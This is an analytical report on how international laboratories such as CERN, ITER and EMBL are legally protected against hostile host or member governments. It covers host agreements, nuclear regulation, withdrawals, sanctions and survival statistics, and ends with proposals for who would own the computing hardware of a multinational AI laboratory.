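The Italian agreement deals most fully with utilities. If the supply of electricity, water or another public service fails, the authorities must treat EMBL's needs as equal to those of essential government departments. Italy must also install emergency power equipment at the site. A hostile government could still cut the main supply in breach of the agreement, but the equipment would give the laboratory time to save its experiments. Any project that uses a lot of electricity, including a data centre, could use a clause like this.

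Switzerland made the broadest promise on visas. It must help member states' representatives to enter and stay, whatever its relations with their governments, and must do the same for anyone CERN invites, of any nationality. ITER's staff depend more on French officials because they need the special identity card, which an uncooperative government could issue slowly. France has promised only to do everything it can to make entry easier for outside experts.

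### Security and disputes

CERN's agreements with Switzerland and France both contain a security exception much like the one in CERN's protocol. ITER's agreement with France has no general exception of this kind, but it gives the French authorities strong powers over safety.

A treaty in the United Nations' collection, *Agreement between the Swiss Federal Council, the Government of the French Republic* (2016), covers emergencies at CERN. Emergency crews from either host state may enter the site without being asked after a fire or serious accident that threatens people or the host's security. CERN normally commands the operation, but the host takes over if it considers its own security in danger. The host may also take over for any other reason, as long as it tells CERN immediately. It must then consult CERN about its methods and consider the likely damage to CERN's installations. The rules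 are sensible for a real fire, but they let the host judge how serious the danger is.

If CERN and Switzerland disagree about the 1955 agreement, either can take the dispute to a three-member tribunal. Each side appoints one member, and these two choose the chair. If they cannot agree, the President of the International Court of Justice appoints the chair. But the agreement has no procedure for filling the seat if one side refuses to appoint its member, so a government might be able to stall the case by refusing.

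ITER can demand arbitration against France, which it cannot do against its own members. But the two sides must first meet to settle the procedure, and ITER's agreement with France does not name anyone to appoint an arbitrator if one side refuses to cooperate. The 2016 emergency agreement at CERN sends disputes that the CERN Council's president cannot settle to a single arbitrator under the rules of the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague. This is better because the rules include a way to appoint the arbitrator when the parties disagree.

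### CERN's site across a border

CERN expanded into France because its original site was right beside the border and, according to Taittinger, the next installations could only go on the French side for technical reasons.

The two hosts divided their powers in the Swiss Federal Council's *Convention entre le Conseil fédéral de la Confédération suisse et le Gouvernement* (1965). Each country's law applies on its own part of the site, subject to that country's agreements with CERN. Officials may act only on their own side, apart from listed exceptions. In an urgent criminal case, for example, Swiss police may arrest a suspect on the French part but must hand the person over to French officers.

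The French-Swiss border gives CERN some protection because neither government has authority over the whole site. If one host turned hostile, its officials could lawfully close only the part in their own country, and CERN could keep its offices, records and bank accounts in the other country. The other host would also have a strong reason to object, because it would lose much of the value of its own investment.

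The accelerators limit this advantage because the largest ones cross the border. When CERN (2010) asked its council to approve a safety agreement, it described its installations as a single entity from a technical point of view. If either host closed its part of a ring, the whole machine would stop, so for this equipment a second host adds another government that can halt the work. The 1965 convention also ends on the same day as either host's agreement with CERN. A border site would be more useful to a project whose equipment can work in separate units, because the units in one country could continue if the other country closed its units.

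Dividing a site between two legal systems creates difficulties even when everyone cooperates. Before the new safety agreement, CERN worked under one set of radiation arrangements with France and another with Switzerland. Contractors working on both sides faced two sets of labour law until 2014, when a new protocol began to apply the law of the country where most of the work was likely to take place. The safety agreement also requires a fair division of CERN's radioactive waste between the hosts, which have to dispose of it.

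### EMBL's arbitration with Germany

Host states and organizations also have ordinary disagreements, often about money. EMBL and Germany took one to an arbitral tribunal, which gave its award on 29 June 1990. The dispute concerned EMBL's exemption from taxes and customs duties and the privileges of its Director-General, according to the case report *European Molecular Biology Laboratory Arbitration* (1997).

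The parties to the tax dispute disagreed about what counts as an official activity. A narrow reading would exempt only work directly connected with the laboratory's specific objectives, while a wider one would exempt anything that tends to promote them. An experiment would qualify under either reading, but a guest house for visiting scientists might qualify only under the wider one. The parties also disagreed about whether the Director-General should have a diplomat's privileges by analogy, or only those in the headquarters agreement.

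Neither question threatened EMBL's existence, but a host that interprets "official activities" narrowly can gradually tax much of what a laboratory does. The case is mildly encouraging for founders because Germany and EMBL let arbitrators decide the dispute, and EMBL still has its headquarters in Heidelberg. It is weaker evidence about a host that wants the laboratory gone, since such a government might not cooperate with a tribunal.

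Founders can settle many questions about official activities and privileges in the agreement itself. ITER's agreement with France defines its official activities to include its administration and everything it does to achieve the purpose set out in its treaty. It also gives the Director-General and principal deputy the privileges of heads of diplomatic missions. EMBL's agreement with Italy lists the Director-General's privileges, and gives fewer to an Italian Director-General than to a foreign one.

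### Where the host's law still applies

A laboratory with immunity remains part of the host state's territory. Under EMBL's agreement with France, published in the Journal officiel as *Décret 77-997* (1977), French law governs EMBL's activities there unless the agreement or EMBL's founding treaty provides otherwise. French courts also hear employment disputes that EMBL's own staff rules do not cover.

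Grammatico-Vidal explains that ITER, by contrast, follows its own treaty and international law, and applies French law only where the treaty expressly requires it or where ITER has accepted it in a contract. But Article 14 of the ITER Agreement requires ITER to observe French law on subjects including nuclear safety, radiation protection, licensing, occupational health and the environment. These rules affect almost every important decision about the design and construction of a fusion machine.

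France classifies ITER as a "basic nuclear installation", the same legal category as a nuclear power station. ITER was the first such installation in France operated by an international organization. The organization became a nuclear operator in French law when it applied for its construction licence, and France authorized the installation by decree in November 2012. France regulated its earlier fusion machine, Tore Supra, under industrial environmental law instead, as Britain did with the Joint European Torus.

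The headquarters agreement is meant to reconcile French inspections with the inviolability of ITER's premises. France and the Director-General agree on a programme that sets a minimum and maximum number of inspections, including unannounced ones. For nuclear safety, the initial range was five to ten a year. The Director-General is deemed to have consented to these inspections, so inspectors do not need permission on arrival. The maximum offers some protection against harassment, but it does not apply to extra inspections after the authorities find a problem.

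If France believes that ITER is breaking the safety rules, France must first notify the organization of the corrections it wants. If the two find no solution by the deadline, France can impose protective measures and, in an emergency, order ITER to stop operating its installations. When the danger is serious and imminent, France can take these measures without waiting.

CERN has more freedom. France does not classify its accelerators as basic nuclear installations, and under the safety agreement CERN writes its own radiation rules. The French and Swiss authorities then certify that these rules give guarantees equivalent to those in their national regulations. In the draft CERN put to its council, the host states kept their right to take measures for their own security, which could include asking CERN to suspend operations. The parties concluded the agreement in November 2010, and it came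 into force on 16 September 2011 (Swiss Federal Council, 2010).

CERN's system might suit another project with unusual equipment because the people who know the equipment best write the rules. But ITER's members may have had good reasons to accept full French licensing. People who live near a nuclear installation will probably trust a national regulator more than an organization that certifies itself, or even one whose rules need outside certification.

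### The French regulator's 2022 decision

ITER's experience since 2022 shows how much this power matters. In 2013 the French nuclear safety authority, ASN, set a hold point, a stage that an operator may not pass without the regulator's approval. Perrier (2022), who headed ITER's safety and quality department, wrote in *Tokamak assembly hold point* that ITER could not weld together the first two sections of its vacuum vessel, the steel chamber that will contain the fusion fuel, until ASN was satisfied about several safety questions. Perrier added that the project considered the welding irreversible.

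ITER applied for approval on 1 February 2021, and ASN had a year to decide. ASN refused a week before the deadline. Its *Demande d’engagement de l’assemblage des équipements du tokamak à l’intérieur du cryostat* (2022), a three-page letter to the Director-General, explained the decision.

ASN worried most about radiation and weight. The expected neutron exposure exceeded the maximum ITER had designed the installation for, and ITER's radiation maps did not show that workers would be safe. ITER had not finished designing the shielding. More shielding would reduce the radiation but add weight to the concrete slab under the machine. ITER's model of the slab left out recent changes in weight and some existing damage, including places where the slab had separated from its earthquake bearings.

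The first two vessel sections also had the wrong dimensions at the edges where ITER planned to join them, so ASN could not be sure that the welding method would work. It advised ITER not to do anything to the sections that would be difficult to reverse, and recommended a thorough design review with outside experts before ITER submitted a new application.

Perrier wrote a month later that the refusal had not yet delayed assembly, since the second section was still months from ready. ITER hoped to send ASN the main answers by the middle of the year, but the delay was much longer. Physics Today's *ITER appears unstoppable despite recent setbacks* reported that the hold was still in force in late June 2023, when an ASN spokesperson said that ITER had not yet satisfactorily answered the regulator's concerns.

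By then ITER had problems of its own that would have stopped the work anyway. Its engineers had found defects in the cooling pipes of the thermal shield, which insulates the very cold magnets. World Nuclear News' *Defects found in two key components of ITER's tokamak* quoted Pietro Barabaschi, ITER's Director-General since 2022, saying that the project had to remove a module already placed in the assembly pit. It is therefore hard to tell how much time ITER lost because of the regulator alone. If ASN had approved the welding in January 2022, ITER might have joined the sections before finding the faulty pipes, which would have made the repair much harder.

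ITER repaired the parts and adopted a new schedule in which it demonstrates the machine's safety in stages. Barabaschi (2025) wrote that the project had regained the regulator's trust. ITER has been lowering modules into the pit again since April 2025, and World Nuclear News' *In pictures* reported that the sixth of nine had arrived. Under the plan in *Machine Assembly ITER Core*, a presentation from the same month, all the modules were to be in the pit by the end of 2027 at the latest, before ITER began welding the vessel.

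In April 2026 the regulator's successor, ASNR, helped the project by agreeing to exclude the vacuum vessel from French and European rules on pressure equipment, according to the ITER Organization's *Key ruling on ITER vessel strengthens fit-for-purpose fusion regulatory approach* (2026). The vessel mainly has to withstand electromagnetic forces, so rules written for boilers and pressurized tanks suited it poorly.

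None of this suggests that France was trying to harm ITER. The faults were physical, ITER had reported some of them itself, and ASN was legally independent of the government. The problem for founders is that a hostile host could send a very similar letter. Almost any first-of-a-kind machine has unresolved safety questions, and an outsider would find it hard to tell excessive caution from bad faith.

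Arbitration may be too slow to help, and lawyers are not ideally qualified to assess engineering such as a concrete slab. Founders could instead set up a standing panel of independent engineers to review a regulator's refusal within a few months. The machine would stay off during the review, so the host would not have to accept a danger it had identified. Even if the panel could not overrule the regulator, a government would find it more embarrassing to maintain a refusal that the panel thought unjustified.

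### Ending the agreement or moving away

Either CERN or Switzerland can ask to revise their 1955 agreement. If the negotiations fail, either can end it on two years' notice. Two years is enough time to find new offices but far too little to build another accelerator. ITER's agreement is safer in this respect because it lasts as long as the founding treaty and gives neither side a right to end it by notice.

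The founding treaties of CERN and EMBL also fix their seats. CERN's is in Geneva and EMBL's is in Heidelberg (United Nations, 1974), and neither Switzerland nor Germany can change this alone. But a seat fixed by treaty is of limited use if the host has withdrawn its promises about police, taxes and visas, and it makes it harder for the organization to leave.

The International Court of Justice considered such a move in 1980. The World Health Organization (WHO) had its regional office for the eastern Mediterranean in Alexandria, under a host agreement with Egypt signed in 1951. After Egypt made peace with Israel in 1979, other Arab states wanted to transfer the office to Jordan. The 1951 agreement had a clause much like CERN's, allowing termination on two years' notice if negotiations over a revision failed. WHO's members disagreed about whether the clause applied to a transfer, so the organization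 asked the Court for an advisory opinion.

The judges based their answer on the long relationship between a host and an organization rather than on the disputed clause. They found that this relationship creates duties to cooperate in good faith. WHO and Egypt had to consult each other about whether and how the office could move. If it did move, they had to negotiate an orderly transfer with as little harm as possible to WHO's work and Egypt's interests. Whichever side wanted the move also had to give the other reasonable notice. The Court did not set a period but thought the notice clauses in host agreements gave some indication of what was reasonable. In the end, the office stayed in Egypt.

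An organization whose host agreement lacks a notice clause can use the opinion to argue that the host may not simply order it to leave. But what counts as "reasonable" notice depends on the circumstances, and an advisory opinion is not binding. For a large machine, reasonable notice might be ten years or more, and founders would be wise to specify the period in the agreement while the host still wants the project.

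A host can also break its agreement without ending it. The Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO) had kept an observer mission at the United Nations in New York since 1974, when the General Assembly invited it to take part. In December 1987 the US Congress passed a law that barred the PLO from maintaining an office in the United States. The UN considered this a breach of its 1947 headquarters agreement and asked for arbitration, as the agreement allowed. The US government instead asked a domestic court to close the mission.

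On 26 April 1988 the International Court of Justice held unanimously that the United States had to accept arbitration. It relied on the principle that a state cannot use its own law to excuse failing to carry out a treaty. The American government did not go to arbitration, but in June a federal judge in New York refused to close the mission. He found that Congress had not clearly shown that it meant to override the headquarters agreement. The government decided not to appeal, and the mission stayed open.

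The UN kept the mission, but the ruling gave it little security. In American courts, a later statute prevails over an earlier treaty if Congress makes its intention clear, so a more carefully drafted law might have succeeded. France's constitution ranks a properly ratified treaty above ordinary statutes, provided the other party also applies it. ITER's agreement is therefore better protected against a hostile French parliament than a similar agreement in the United States would be against Congress. How a country ranks treaties against later statutes is worth checking before choosing it as a host.

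Visas have proved harder to protect. The UN's headquarters agreement requires the United States not to impede travel by people the UN has invited, but the American government has refused some of them visas, giving security reasons. In November 1988 it refused one to Yasser Arafat, the PLO's chairman, who wanted to address the General Assembly. The Assembly moved the debate to Geneva so that he could speak. In August 2025 the United States refused visas to the Palestinian president, Mahmoud Abbas, and other officials before the Assembly's annual session. The Assembly voted to let Abbas speak by video, which he did in September.

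Such refusals would be harder for a laboratory to work around. Diplomats can meet in another city or speak by video, but an engineer may have to be beside the machine to repair it. If the host refused visas to one member's staff, the organization could train people of other nationalities to do their work and let the excluded staff help remotely. It would need to prepare before this happened, because the host could refuse visas much faster than a tribunal could rule on the refusal.

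## What legal status does not protect: money, membership and supplies

The United Nations has kept its headquarters in New York through these quarrels, but it depends on its host for 22 per cent of its regular budget. The United States has often paid late or withheld part of the money. A government that respects a project's premises, staff and property can still stop paying, leave, use its vote for political ends or cut the project off from its suppliers.

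### Unpaid contributions

A member state that does not pay its contribution still owes the money, but its own courts may be unable to enforce the treaty, as in the Tin Council case. If the organization sued in another country, the debtor could claim immunity there as a foreign state. Parliaments also usually approve the money one year at a time, so a later parliament can put the state in default without repealing the treaty.

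In December 2007, two months after the ITER treaty came into force, Congress provided about $11 million of the roughly $160 million the American government had requested for the project for 2008. The United States remained a member and later resumed its funding, but the other members had no court in which they could demand the missing money.

Organizations mostly punish arrears by taking away the debtor's vote, as CERN and EMBL do. Under the UN Charter, a member loses its vote in the General Assembly once it owes as much as its contributions for the previous two years, unless the Assembly accepts that it could not pay. The Assembly did not enforce this rule the first time it was seriously tested. In 1962 the International Court of Justice advised that the Assembly could charge all members for two peacekeeping operations. The Soviet Union and France still refused to pay, and by 1964 the Soviet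 Union owed enough to lose its vote. The Assembly avoided a confrontation by holding almost its entire 1964 session without votes. In August 1965 the United States stopped insisting on the penalty and reserved the right to claim a similar exemption itself.

UNESCO, the UN's educational, scientific and cultural organization, did apply its rule to a large member. After it admitted Palestine in 2011, two American laws from the 1990s barred the United States from paying its share, 22 per cent of the budget. The United States lost its vote in 2013 but did not resume payment, and it left at the end of 2018. When it returned in 2023, it agreed to pay off arrears of more than $600 million. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026), in *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, attribute the return partly to improvements in UNESCO's management and partly to American worries about China's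 influence there. The debt did not keep the United States in UNESCO, but the other members could claim it when the United States wanted to return.

An organization may not be able to wait ten years for that. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, describes how failing organizations often run out of money: members stop paying dues and send fewer and less senior delegates to meetings, until the organization may be unable to hire staff. Founders can reduce the danger by collecting much of the construction money early and placing it in a fund the organization owns. A hostile government would then have to get past the organization's immunities to recover the money. Finance ministries dislike paying years in advance, so early payment is easiest to arrange when a project is new and popular.

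### The American withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

On 4 February 2025, President Trump ordered a review of every intergovernmental organization the United States belonged to and every treaty it had joined. On 7 January 2026, he directed government departments to withdraw from 66 bodies as soon as possible. The Federal Register's *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026) lists 35 bodies outside the United Nations and 31 within it. According to the American Society of International Law, the government considered the bodies redundant, mismanaged, ineffective or opposed to American interests.

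ITER and CERN are not on the list, though the United States has never been a member of CERN. This is only mildly reassuring, because Trump wrote that he was still reviewing further findings.

The list is less drastic than it looks. The United States belongs to about 90 formal intergovernmental organizations, and von Borzyskowski and Vabulas note that only a few of them are on the list, including the International Tropical Timber Organization and the International Lead and Zinc Study Group. Most of the other non-UN entries are forums, coalitions, funds and programmes. Some of the UN bodies do not have states as members. The International Law Commission, for example, consists of lawyers who serve as individuals. Trump therefore defined withdrawal from UN bodies as ending American participation or funding as far as the law permits.

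Trump relied on his general authority under "the Constitution and the laws of the United States of America" and cited no statute specifically allowing him to withdraw. The Constitution requires two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty but has no rule for leaving one. In 1979, when members of Congress challenged President Carter's decision to end a defence treaty with Taiwan, the Supreme Court dismissed the case without deciding who had the power to end a treaty.

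Congress can try to settle the question in advance. In 2023 it barred the president from leaving NATO without either an Act of Congress or the approval of two-thirds of the Senate. The founders of a joint project could ask members to pass similar laws. A later parliament could repeal such a law, but a president or prime minister would need parliament's support to leave.

Most organizations have a waiting period of six months to a year before a withdrawal takes effect, which gives both sides a chance to bargain. In 2018 Trump announced that the United States would leave the Universal Postal Union, which coordinates international mail. He obtained lower costs for the United States and cancelled the withdrawal before the period ended. The remaining members of a joint project could use the waiting period to persuade a government to stay, but that government would probably ask for something in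 return.

Organizations have also continued without the United States. It announced its departure from the World Health Organization (WHO) in January 2025 and has since left. The remaining members adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas suggest that such a broad treaty might have been impossible if the United States had still been involved. Their suggestion is speculative, because the United States took part in most of the negotiations, which began in 2021. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas also expect the loss of American contributions to shrink WHO's programmes.

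A large member's departure can also encourage others to leave. The United Kingdom left the UN Industrial Development Organization in 2012, and eight more states followed by 2017, including France, Belgium and New Zealand. Most withdrawals involve one state with its own complaint, but a series of departures like this would be dangerous for a laboratory with only seven members.

### CERN's decision on Russia and Belarus

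Governments also bring their politics into an organization through its governing council. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, CERN's members used its council to respond to the war.

Russia was an observer at CERN, not a member, and its institutes worked at the laboratory under a cooperation agreement. The council suspended Russia's observer status on 8 March 2022, two weeks after the invasion. The council also suspended exchanges of money, materials and people with Russia and Belarus, according to World Nuclear News' *CERN's decision to end cooperation with Russian scientists criticised by Moscow*. Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024) adds that in spring 2023 the experimental teams decided to omit the names of Russian institutes from their papers' author lists.

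These cooperation agreements normally run for five years and renew automatically unless one side gives at least six months' written notice. In December 2023, CERN announced that it would let its agreement with Belarus expire on 27 June 2024 and its agreement with Russia on 30 November 2024 (CERN, 2023). Scientists from Russian institutes who held CERN passes in the spring and summer of 2022 could keep working until the agreement with Russia expired, but Meduza's *Concerning CERN* (2024) reported that CERN would issue no new passes.

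A CERN spokesman said in September 2024 that the decision affected fewer than 500 scientists at Russian institutes, according to Dawn's *500 scientists to be impacted if Europe lab cuts Russia ties*. About 15 Belarusians had reportedly already lost access. The Kyiv Independent's *CERN ends cooperation with Russian institutes* later reported a figure of about 350 Russians, perhaps because some had found posts elsewhere by then. Even 500 would be less than 4 per cent of the roughly 13,000 visitors CERN had in 2017. Russian and Belarusian scientists who worked for institutes in other countries could stay.

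CERN's council made an exception for the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR) in Dubna, near Moscow. JINR is an international organization, so it had its own agreement with CERN, separate from Russia's. CERN's *Support to MPAs who are affiliated to JINR* confirms that the council chose not to end that agreement but kept the March 2022 restrictions. For instance, CERN scientists could no longer sit on JINR's scientific councils and committees, and the two organizations cancelled their joint conferences.

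JINR's separate legal status allowed the council to treat the institute differently from its host country. This is a modest benefit of legal personality for an organization whose host has become unpopular. The status did not decide the outcome, because the council could have ended that agreement too.

When CERN ended its cooperation with Russia, its members were directing their own organization, as its convention entitles them to do, and none was trying to damage it. Many other scientific institutions took similar steps. CERN is legally independent of each member government, but the governments acting together still control it. CERN needed only to give notice to end the cooperation, so a country that wants lasting access to a joint project should join as a member if it can.

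Members can also damage an organization by blocking its decisions. The World Trade Organization appoints the judges of its Appellate Body by consensus. The United States blocked new appointments, and by December 2019 too few judges remained to hear an appeal. The organization kept its legal personality, staff and building in Geneva but lost one of its main functions. Founders could prevent this by letting existing office-holders stay until the members agree on their successors.

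### Sanctions on the International Criminal Court

The International Criminal Court has most of the legal protection a joint project could have. Its founding treaty makes it a legal person, its seat is in The Hague under an agreement with the Netherlands, and it has more than 120 member states. The United States is not a member and objects to the court's efforts to investigate and prosecute people whose governments have not accepted its jurisdiction.

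In February 2025 Trump issued an executive order that allows his government to freeze the American assets of International Criminal Court officials it lists, and to forbid Americans and American companies to do business with them. On 18 August 2026 the government listed the court's president, Tomoko Akane of Japan, and a senior trial lawyer, Abdoulaye Seye of Senegal, according to Human Rights Watch's *US sanctions 2 more International Criminal Court officials* (2026). It had already sanctioned the chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, and, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *ICC’s ‘deep concern’ at fresh US sanctions* (2026), eight judges.

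An Associated Press report in Newsday described the effects on individual officials. Khan's bank accounts were closed, and Microsoft cancelled his court email address, though the company has said that it never stopped serving the court as a whole. Kimberly Prost, a Canadian judge, immediately lost the use of her credit cards, and her Amazon voice assistant stopped responding to her. The United States had listed her for voting to allow an investigation into alleged crimes in Afghanistan, including some by American troops.

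The officials' immunity was of little use against this, because it does not oblige a bank to keep them as customers. The United States had also never agreed to grant them immunity.

The International Criminal Court depends heavily on American technology companies for its daily work, according to Justice Info's *How sanctions can weaponize US tech against the ICC*. It has responded by replacing Microsoft Office with a German open-source product, DW reported. DW also quoted the legal scholar Kai Ambos, who worries about overcompliance, in which companies outside the United States refuse to work with the court because they fear for their American business.

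As of August 2026, the United States had sanctioned individual officials but not the court as a whole. One expert told Courthouse News that if it sanctioned enough officials and partners, others would no longer know how to deal with the court safely, and the effect could be much like sanctioning the court itself. Patryk Labuda, a professor of international law in Vienna, argued in the same article that the sanctions had in some ways strengthened the court's credibility, and that it was continuing its work as best it could. Both may be right, but greater credibility would not enable the court to pay its staff if its bank withdrew.

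American judges may still limit the sanctions. Human Rights Watch and three other organizations sued the government on 11 August 2026. The government has also made exceptions. *United States sanctions two ICC officials and issues new general license* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Willkie, mentions a new general licence, which permits some dealings the sanctions would otherwise prohibit.

A member that imposed sanctions on its own joint project would face stronger legal objections than the United States does over its sanctions on the court. Sanctions on ITER's staff, for example, would probably breach the commitments the United States made in ITER's treaty. An American supplier would still obey its own government, even if the sanctions breached the treaty. Export controls can stop goods in much the same way.

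A project can prepare for sanctions by using software it can run without the supplier's help, keeping spare parts and dividing its money between banks in different countries. It will probably never replace every supplier, so it should start with those that could stop its work within days. The host state could also forbid companies on its territory from complying with foreign sanctions against the project. The European Union has had a law of this kind since 1996, but it had little effect in 2018, when many European companies left Iran rather than risk their American business.

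### How often international organizations die

These cases show how a government can get around an organization's legal status, but they are not a fair sample, because organizations that nobody attacks rarely make the news. Political scientists have compiled broader records. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's *Death of international organizations* (2018) found that 218 of 561 organizations founded between 1815 and 2005 had ceased to exist by 2015. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas's *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (2024) counted 136 deaths among 532 organizations. Gray focused on economic organizations and also looked for those that survive without achieving much.

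| Study | Organizations covered | What counts as dead | Share dead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eilstrup-Sangiovanni | 561, founded 1815–2005 and followed to 2015 | Dissolved, expired, inactive for over ten years, merged or replaced | 39% |
| Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas | 532, from 1909 to 2014 | Fewer than three members, no full meeting for ten years, or no secretariat; mergers and replacements do not count | About 25% |
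| Gray | 70 economic organizations, from 1948 to 2013 | Inactive, or missing from a standard yearbook | About 10%, and nearly 38% more that meet but achieve little |

The death rates differ partly because of how mergers and replacements are counted. In 1975, two European space organizations merged to form the European Space Agency. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni counts this as two deaths, although European cooperation in space continued. Of her 218 dead organizations, 101 merged with another or had a successor. If these did not count as deaths, her death rate would fall from 39 to about 21 per cent. The higher rate is useful for judging whether a particular legal person will last, and the lower one for judging whether its work will continue.

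Scientific and technical organizations survive relatively well. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's estimates imply that, other things equal, a scientific or technical organization's risk of dying at any given time is about 40 per cent lower than an economic one's, or about 53 per cent lower if mergers and replacements do not count as deaths. In her separate count for the First World War and the decade after it, 2 of 19 technical organizations died, compared with 6 of 10 economic ones.

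She notes that many of the long-lived technical organizations, such as those that standardize post and telecommunications, had great practical value but little geopolitical importance. A laboratory working on something that governments consider decisive for their economies or armed forces might be less safe. Security organizations had the highest death rate of any type when mergers and replacements did not count as deaths.

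Organizations are also more vulnerable when they are young. Of the 218 deaths, 22 per cent came within ten years of the organization's founding and 51 per cent within twenty. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni found that survival rates stabilize at 50 years. CERN and EMBL are both older than that, but ITER is still in its second decade. She warns that older organizations may have survived for reasons other than age, such as having been founded in easier times.

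### Organizations that survive without doing much

A laboratory could keep its legal personality, offices and staff for decades without producing any useful science. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni would count it as surviving. Gray calls such an organization a "zombie" and tries to measure how it differs from one that still does useful work.

Because all 70 organizations in her sample aim to promote free trade, she could compare them by how much their members trade with one another. She used a standard economic model to predict this trade from the size of the members' economies, the distance between them, and any shared border, language or colonial history. She then calculated:

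*trade gap = actual trade − predicted trade*

An organization counted as alive in a given year if it met and its members traded at least as much as the model predicted. If it still met but its members traded less than predicted, it counted as a zombie for that year. By this measure, about 52 per cent of the organizations were alive, nearly 38 per cent were zombies and about 10 per cent were dead.

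Trade is a crude test, since a recession or a quarrel between two members could push it below the prediction even if the secretariat worked well. The percentages cannot be applied directly to laboratories, but Gray's explanation seems relevant to them. Organizations tended to stay active if they could attract good staff and those staff had the authority to carry out policy. One of her examples is CARICOM, a Caribbean trade organization based in Georgetown, Guyana. Guyana was relatively prosperous when CARICOM began, but the organization struggled to fill senior posts as poverty and crime made Georgetown less attractive.

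Gray's results support giving an organization its own staff and some freedom from its members. They also suggest that legal independence is not enough if good engineers refuse to move to the site, so a host's offer of cheap land in an unpopular place may end up costing the project more than it saves.

### Withdrawal and survival

Withdrawals are less common than the news suggests. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found 387 between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year across all countries and organizations. By some calculations, governments carry out only about 10 per cent of their threats to leave. Many of those that leave come back. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas put the share at 40 per cent in their 2024 article and at about half in their 2026 policy brief.

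Withdrawals also seldom come before an organization's death. In their 2024 article, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas report that about 13 per cent of withdrawals were followed at any later time by the organization's death, and that only 7 per cent of the organizations that died had previously lost a member through withdrawal. They argue that when a discontented state leaves, the remaining members often agree with each other more and may find it easier to cooperate.

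They tested whether an organization was more likely to die in the year after a member announced its withdrawal. They found no statistically significant increase, but the estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error running from a risk about 60 per cent lower than usual to one about six times as high. The result shows that withdrawals do not reliably end organizations, but it does not rule out a substantial danger.

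Losing a founding member looks worse. The same method gives a risk about five times as high in the year after a founder announces its withdrawal, with a margin of error from about 1.4 to 20 times. The paper suggests that a founder's departure weakens an organization's leadership and legitimacy. This matters for ITER, where all seven members are founders. However, the dataset contains only 74 founder withdrawals, and CERN survived the departure of Yugoslavia, one of its founders.

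The article also reports that organizations survived better after an economically powerful state left. The estimated effect is so extreme that probably no organization in the data died in the year after such a departure, which could easily happen by chance with only 100 cases. Powerful states may also be more likely to join, and leave, organizations that are strong enough to survive without them. The result therefore does not show that a project would benefit from losing its largest contributor.

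### Legal personality and the survival figures

These studies cannot show whether legal personality helps an organization survive, because none of them tests it separately. Their samples would also make it hard to compare organizations that have it with those that lack it. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni explains that states usually create the organizations she studied through a treaty or similar instrument that gives the organization standing in international law. Looser joint ventures, the natural comparison, are mostly missing from the samples.

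Collecting data on those ventures would not solve the problem, because states do not assign legal personality at random. When states already value a project, they are more likely to negotiate a treaty, grant immunities and build a headquarters for it, and also more likely to keep paying for it.

An invented example shows how misleading a simple comparison could be. Suppose that governments value 100 projects highly, and 80 of these last for twenty years. They care less about another 100, of which only 40 last. Legal personality makes no difference to survival in either group, but governments give it to 90 of the projects they value and 30 of the others. The results would be:

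| | With legal personality | Without legal personality |
|---|---|---|
| Valued projects that last | 72 of 90 | 8 of 10 |
| Other projects that last | 12 of 30 | 28 of 70 |
| All projects that last | 84 of 120 (70%) | 36 of 80 (45%) |

A researcher who saw only the bottom row might conclude that legal personality improved survival by 25 points, although it had no effect. The bias could also understate the effect of legal personality if governments took more legal precautions for projects they expected to be controversial.

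Intelsat's change of status in 1973 is useful evidence, but it is a single case, and Intelsat's market changed greatly between its founding and its privatization. Researchers could learn more from organizations whose legal status changed for reasons unrelated to how much their members valued them, for example because a court unexpectedly narrowed their immunity.

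## Legal form and computing hardware of a joint AI laboratory

Several groups have proposed that states build an advanced AI laboratory together, often citing CERN, ITER or Intelsat as models. Forethought, a research organization, has drafted a treaty for one. As of early October 2026, no group of states appears to have founded such a laboratory. The proposals are fairly detailed on money, staff and purpose, but mostly leave open who would own the compute, meaning the processors and data centres used to train and run AI models. Compute would probably be the laboratory's largest expense, and whoever controlled it could stop the work.

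### Proposals and their legal forms

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a partnership of "bridge powers", countries that have AI researchers, data and computers, but not enough to keep up with the United States and China on their own. The paper estimates that the United States controls about 75 per cent of the world's AI compute, China 15 per cent and the European Union 5 per cent. The partners would pool their computing resources, including Jupiter, a German supercomputer with 24,000 processors, and five planned European "gigafactories" with more than 100,000 AI chips each.

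Abecassis and colleagues leave the legal form to the founding members and do not specify who would own the hardware. They recommend a few core facilities, with members contributing partly in kind. One of their examples is a Franco-British collaboration on training models across separate computing centres, each of which keeps full control of its infrastructure. National ownership therefore seems compatible with their plan, although they want the partnership to minimise its use of machines that are foreign-owned or located in non-member states.

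*Building CERN for AI*, a paper by the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, favors a Joint Undertaking, a public-private body with its own legal personality under Article 187 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. The centre commissioned a comparison of six existing models, including CERN and Euratom, and rejected a new treaty organization because negotiating one would take too long. By contrast, EuroHPC, the Joint Undertaking that runs Europe's shared supercomputers, started work ten months after it was proposed.

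The centre estimates that the laboratory would need €30–35 billion in its first three years, about €25 billion of it for data centres. In its chapters on funding and legal form, the centre does not specify who would own the data centres, but it suggests that host countries might finance their own infrastructure, in which case they would presumably want to own it. A Joint Undertaking can own computing hardware. EuroHPC, for example, already owns several supercomputers that national computing centres house and operate.

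A Joint Undertaking offers good protection against a single hostile government within the EU. The member states create it through a regulation adopted by qualified majority, so no single state can repeal the regulation, and national courts must apply it. But the centre also wants the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada as founding members, and EU regulations do not bind those countries. They would need a separate agreement to protect the laboratory's property on their territory, and negotiating it could use up some of the time the founders had saved.

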